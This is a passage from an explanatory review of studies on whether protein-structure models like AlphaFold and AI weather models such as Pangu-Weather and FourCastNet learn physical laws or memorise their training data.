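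All four models had trained on CDK2 with ATP. Masters and colleagues therefore repeated the test on MEK1, a protein bound to an inhibitor that was not in the training data, and three of the four models again kept the ligand almost where it had been. They also altered 285 other complexes and ran AlphaFold3 on them. Among its more confident predictions, the ligand was within 2 ångströms of its original position in 78% of the unaltered complexes and in 42–52% of the altered ones, depending on the alteration. AlphaFold3 therefore responds to the residues around a ligand, though probably much less than it should. The simulations didn't cover these complexes, so nobody knows how many of the ligands would really have left.

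Results were more mixed when the ligand was altered instead. Adding methyl groups to glucose removes the hydrogen bonds that hold it in place. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of its pocket after the first methyl group, which Masters and colleagues count as the expected response. But in their simulation, glucose stayed bound 81% of the time with one methyl group and 6% with two. The three models that barely moved the glucose after one methyl group were closer to the simulation than Chai-1 was.

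The inputs may explain part of the failure. Most co-folding models also receive the sequences of related proteins, and often known structures to use as templates. Masters and colleagues point out that changing a few residues probably leaves these inputs unchanged, so most of the input still describes a protein that binds ATP. The experiment shows that this information can outweigh the altered residues, but not what the models would do without it.

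### Similarity to the training structures

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, left the molecules unaltered and measured how far each test case lay from the training data. They collected 2,600 protein–ligand systems that became public after the training cutoff of AlphaFold3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and a fourth model, Protenix. For each system they found the most similar training structure, using the score

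similarity = (share of the pocket in common) × (overlap of the two ligands' poses)

A pose is a ligand's position, orientation and shape in the pocket. If two systems share 80% of a pocket and their ligands' poses overlap by 50%, their similarity is 80% × 50% = 40%. For all four models, accuracy rose steadily with similarity. Standard benchmarks don't show this trend because they contain few unfamiliar cases. For example, 87% of the complexes in the benchmark on which AlphaFold3 scored 81% are more than 50% similar to a training structure.

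A network that had learned an approximate law would also do better near its training data, so the trend alone doesn't prove memorisation. The unfamiliar cases might also be harder. Škrinjar and colleagues checked this with a conventional docking program, which scores poses with an approximate formula for the forces. Given the protein's true shape and the location of the pocket, the program did about equally well at every level of similarity to the training data, so the unfamiliar cases are not harder for a physics-based method.

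They also built a version of network B, which lays the new ligand over the ligand from the most similar training structure and makes small adjustments to avoid collisions. On familiar systems, its accuracy came close to AlphaFold3's when they scored only the ligand's position. The comparison favors the copying method because they used the true answer to choose which structure to copy. It still shows that high accuracy on familiar systems requires little more than finding the right example.

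The errors on unfamiliar systems were mostly in the ligand's pose. The models usually found the right pocket and predicted its shape well. They also did better on ligands that appear in many different training proteins. Boltz-2 is a newer model with more than 25,000 additional training entries. Its training data included structures similar to more of the test cases, but it didn't do noticeably better on the cases that remained unfamiliar.

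Other studies disagree on how general the problem is. *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* also reports that accuracy drops substantially on complexes that don't overlap with the training data. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* concludes that co-folding can accurately reproduce the poses of ligands unlike those in training. AlphaFold3 put the centre of 92% of ligands within 2.5 ångströms of the right place, compared with 80% for a docking program. Placing the centre correctly is a looser standard than predicting the correct pose. All the ligands also bind to one protein, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar pockets.

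### The case for a learned energy function

The strongest argument that a protein model has learned physics concerns AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins without ligands. In nature, a protein generally folds into the shape with the lowest free energy, which depends on its sequence. In addition to that sequence, AlphaFold2 usually needs an alignment, a set of related sequences from other organisms. If two residues touch, a mutation in one often favours a mutation in the other, so residues that change together across the alignment are probably close in the folded protein.

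Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, propose that AlphaFold has learned an approximate energy function and needs the alignment only to find roughly the right region among an enormous number of possible shapes. Later layers would then move the structure toward lower energy. They use "energy" to mean any function that is lowest near the true structure and tracks how likely a sequence is to take a given shape, not the thermodynamic quantity.

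To test this, they gave AlphaFold2 a protein's sequence without an alignment, plus a candidate structure, or decoy, as a template. They hid the decoy's own sequence and most of its side chains, because a matching sequence made the network overconfident. They then scored the decoy by

score = (confidence in each residue's surroundings) × (confidence in the overall shape) × (similarity of decoy and output)

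The first two factors in the score are confidence estimates that AlphaFold2 itself produces. Roney and Ovchinnikov tested the score on 133 proteins, each with thousands of decoys. Its ranking of the decoys had an average correlation of 0.925 with their true quality, compared with 0.831 for a specialised neural network and 0.760 for the hand-built energy function of Rosetta, a program for modelling proteins. They then used proteins from a 2020 prediction contest as a fresh sample, and the score again beat every competing method.

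Simple recall can't explain this, because AlphaFold2 predicted the 133 structures badly without a template or an alignment. Its predictions had an average similarity to the true structures of 0.408, where 1 is a perfect match. But the network may have stored structures that it can retrieve only with a hint. If a rough decoy were enough, the output would be close to the true structure for every decoy, and the third factor alone would rank the decoys correctly. The results on the fresh proteins make this less likely, unless the training data contained similar structures. Roney and Ovchinnikov's account fits the results well, but their evidence comes from the network's outputs and doesn't show an energy in any particular layer.

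### Proteins with two shapes

Fold-switching proteins allow a harder test, because the same sequence takes two very different shapes that both occur in nature and may differ little in energy. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, applied Roney and Ovchinnikov's ranking method to such pairs. It picked the lower-energy shape only half the time, no better than guessing. AlphaFold2's learned function therefore seems to separate good structures from bad ones without reliably ranking two good ones. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins*, a study of how proteins bind to a partner called LC8, reaches a compatible conclusion. It reports evidence for a learned energy function but describes it as unlikely to resemble the natural one except near the energy minima.

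Chakravarty and colleagues also used several versions of AlphaFold to generate more than 280,000 predictions for 92 fold-switching proteins. The predictions recovered both shapes for only 32 of the proteins, although the training data probably included both shapes for most of the 92. For seven proteins outside the training data, the predictions recovered the alternative shape of only one, the closest relative of RfaH, a protein that was probably in the training data. Five of the seven are relatives of RfaH, so the sample is narrow.

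Chakravarty and colleagues also used RfaH to examine what happens partway through AlphaFold2's computation. One end of this bacterial protein forms helices at first and refolds into flat sheets when the protein binds its partners. AlphaFold2 extracts constraints from the alignment, builds a structure, and can then feed the result back in for further rounds. In its predictions, this end of RfaH consisted of sheets after the first pass and turned into helices over later rounds. When the researchers ran the alignment from each later round through a single fresh pass, they always got sheets. They conclude that the helices came from structures memorised in training, not from the alignment.

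The result also fits Roney and Ovchinnikov's account. The helical shape has the lower energy for the whole protein, so a network that moved toward lower energy should also predict it. Another experiment by Chakravarty and colleagues distinguishes the two accounts better. They entered only the sequence of the part that switches, which forms sheets in the laboratory when it is separated from the rest of the protein. All 25 predictions were helical. These predictions match the training structure and contradict the physics, although a rough general rule about which sequences tend to form helices could cause the same mistake.

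Removing structures from the training set tests memorisation more directly. In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2025) used CFold, a version of AlphaFold2's network trained on fewer structures, to test how well this architecture predicts alternative shapes that were not in its training data. They attribute some of AlphaFold2's successes to its training set.

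### Disturbing an average atmosphere

AI weather models take the state of the atmosphere and predict its state some hours later, then repeat the step. Most learn from ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) tested whether one such model, Pangu-Weather, responds to disturbances as a real atmosphere would.

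They started from x̄, the average atmosphere of a season, which is smoother than any state in the training data. Left alone, the model would drift away from this average, so they subtracted the drift at every step:

x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − (N(x̄) − x̄) + f

Here x is the state of the atmosphere, N is Pangu-Weather and f is an optional source of heat. Without a disturbance, the average state now stays constant, so any change comes from what the researchers add.

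In one experiment, researchers lowered the air pressure in the middle of the atmosphere over a small area without changing anything else, including the wind. Air should start to flow towards the low pressure and then, in the northern hemisphere, turn to the right because the Earth rotates. After one hour, the model's wind was blowing inwards at about 5 metres per second. After three hours, it had reached about 10 metres per second and begun to turn. After six hours, it was blowing almost along the lines of equal pressure, as large-scale winds usually do. This timing is plausible, because at that latitude the Earth's rotation takes about nine hours to turn the plane of a pendulum's swing by a quarter turn.

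In another experiment, they placed areas of low pressure over the tropical Atlantic. Those more than about 5 hectopascals (hPa) below average grew into hurricanes, and weaker ones did not. When they set the humidity to zero, a disturbance that had grown quickly now died out, as it should, because hurricanes draw their energy from condensing water vapour. The model also responded realistically to steady heating in the tropics and to a disturbance over the North Pacific.

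Hakim and Masanam had expected local disturbances to affect the whole globe at once, since nothing in training prevented it. They conclude that the model encodes realistic physics. The pressure experiment supports this best, because an imbalance that extreme is rare in real weather. A simpler explanation for the humidity result is that the model associates dry air with the absence of storms. Hakim and Masanam judged realism by comparing the model's responses with published theory and observations, not by running the same disturbances in a physics-based model.

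Researchers who have made that comparison for other models have found failures. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) compared an AI model called SFNO with a physics-based model on a 2017 California storm in an altered climate. Within 24 hours, SFNO had lost almost all of the effect of the altered climate.

The comparison matters even more when researchers search for disturbances instead of choosing them. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used gradient descent through a weather model to find small changes that would turn 2022's Hurricane Fiona into a storm like Hurricane Sandy. The altered storm followed a track similar to Sandy's, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. Such a search could also find inputs that exploit the model's errors, much as searches for successful edits can select misleading ones. *Error Growth Dynamic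 and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) describes a suitable check, in which researchers find fast-growing disturbances with the AI model FuXi and then run them in a physics-based model.

### Training without the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, retrained a weather model called FourCastNet on five versions of the record from 1979 to 2015:

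- the full record
- the record without any moment when pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5
- the record with a quarter of its moments removed at random, but with the strong cyclones kept
- two records without strong cyclones in one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific

The researchers trained five networks on each version from different random starts, then tested them on the 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa.

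Networks trained on the full record forecast the intensification fairly well, though they underestimated it, and so did those trained on the randomly reduced record. The smaller amount of data therefore does not explain why networks trained without strong tropical cyclones produced forecasts that barely went below 980 hPa. When Sun and colleagues started these networks from a cyclone stronger than any in their training data, the networks predicted that it would weaken. Yet they predicted everyday weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of strong ones about as well as the others, so ordinary accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem.

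The networks' training data included pressures below 988 hPa outside the tropics, where different processes drive storms, but this didn't help them forecast strong tropical cyclones. Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help. Networks whose training data lacked strong cyclones in only one basin forecast pressures well below 970 hPa for many of that basin's storms, even though their inputs implicitly reveal the location.

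The failure shows that these networks don't apply a law of intensification that covers both weak and strong cyclones, though they may still have learned some physics from the weak ones. Intensification depends on clouds much smaller than the models' grid cells, so data on weak cyclones may not contain enough information to work out how strong ones grow.

Sun and colleagues also tested a physical law directly. Away from the Earth's surface, the winds around a cyclone should approximately satisfy

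g · (slope of a surface of equal pressure) = V²/r + f·V

where V is the wind speed, r the distance from the centre, g the acceleration of gravity, and f a number that depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. For a wind of 50 metres per second, 50 kilometres from the centre at 20° north, the surface must rise by about 5.4 metres per kilometre. The storms in ERA5 satisfy this balance. FourCastNet's forecasts violate it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even after training on the full record. A network can therefore forecast a cyclone's central pressure fairly well without respecting the relation between pressure and wind. Blurring may explain part of this. A forecast that averages several possible storms breaks the balance even if each storm satisfies it, because the average of V² is larger than the square of the average V.

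Newer models forecast extremes much better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates three models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. One of them, FGN, predicted tracks better than the leading physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 cyclones from 2025 in the comparison. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that a network trained partly on a database of cyclones forecast intensity better than a specialised physics-based model. *Beyond the record* (2026) disputes the general claim that AI models fail beyond historical extremes. However, good forecasts by models trained on many strong cyclones don't contradict the FourCastNet result, because the networks that failed lacked such cyclones in their training data.

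### A record storm in Dubai

In April 2024, Dubai had 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, averaged over an area 100 kilometres square. Its 12-hour maximum in the training data of three AI weather models was 33 millimetres. Two of the models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. The third, FuXi, got the timing and location right but predicted less than 33 millimetres.

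Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, attribute this apparent success beyond the training data to the model having learned from storms elsewhere. They distinguish extrapolation, in which a model learns from weaker events in the same place, from translocation, in which it learns from equally strong events in other places. The training data contained many storms of the same type, with as much rain or more, between 20° and 50° north.

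A lookup table could do something similar. If network B compared pendulums only by length and ignored the wallpaper, its predictions would be correct for a pendulum of familiar length in front of new wallpaper, but would still fail at 4 metres. Translocation is therefore evidence that a model has learned something not tied to one location, but not that it has learned a law that holds at any intensity.

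To find out how the models made the forecast, Sun and colleagues calculated how strongly the predicted rain at Dubai depends on each input at each place on the map, a pattern called the effective receptive field. They also fine-tuned the models on a modified training set. They report that both analyses support translocation, and they found no evidence of extrapolation. Retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the similar storms, as in the cyclone experiment, would be a more decisive test, but they considered it too expensive.

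A receptive field shows which parts of the current weather affect a forecast, but not which past storms the network learned from or whether a layer encodes a quantity such as the flow of moisture. Moisture flow would be a good quantity to probe for and intervene on, because the wind and the humidity at Dubai were each within their historical range, and only their combination, the amount of moisture moving north, was unprecedented there.
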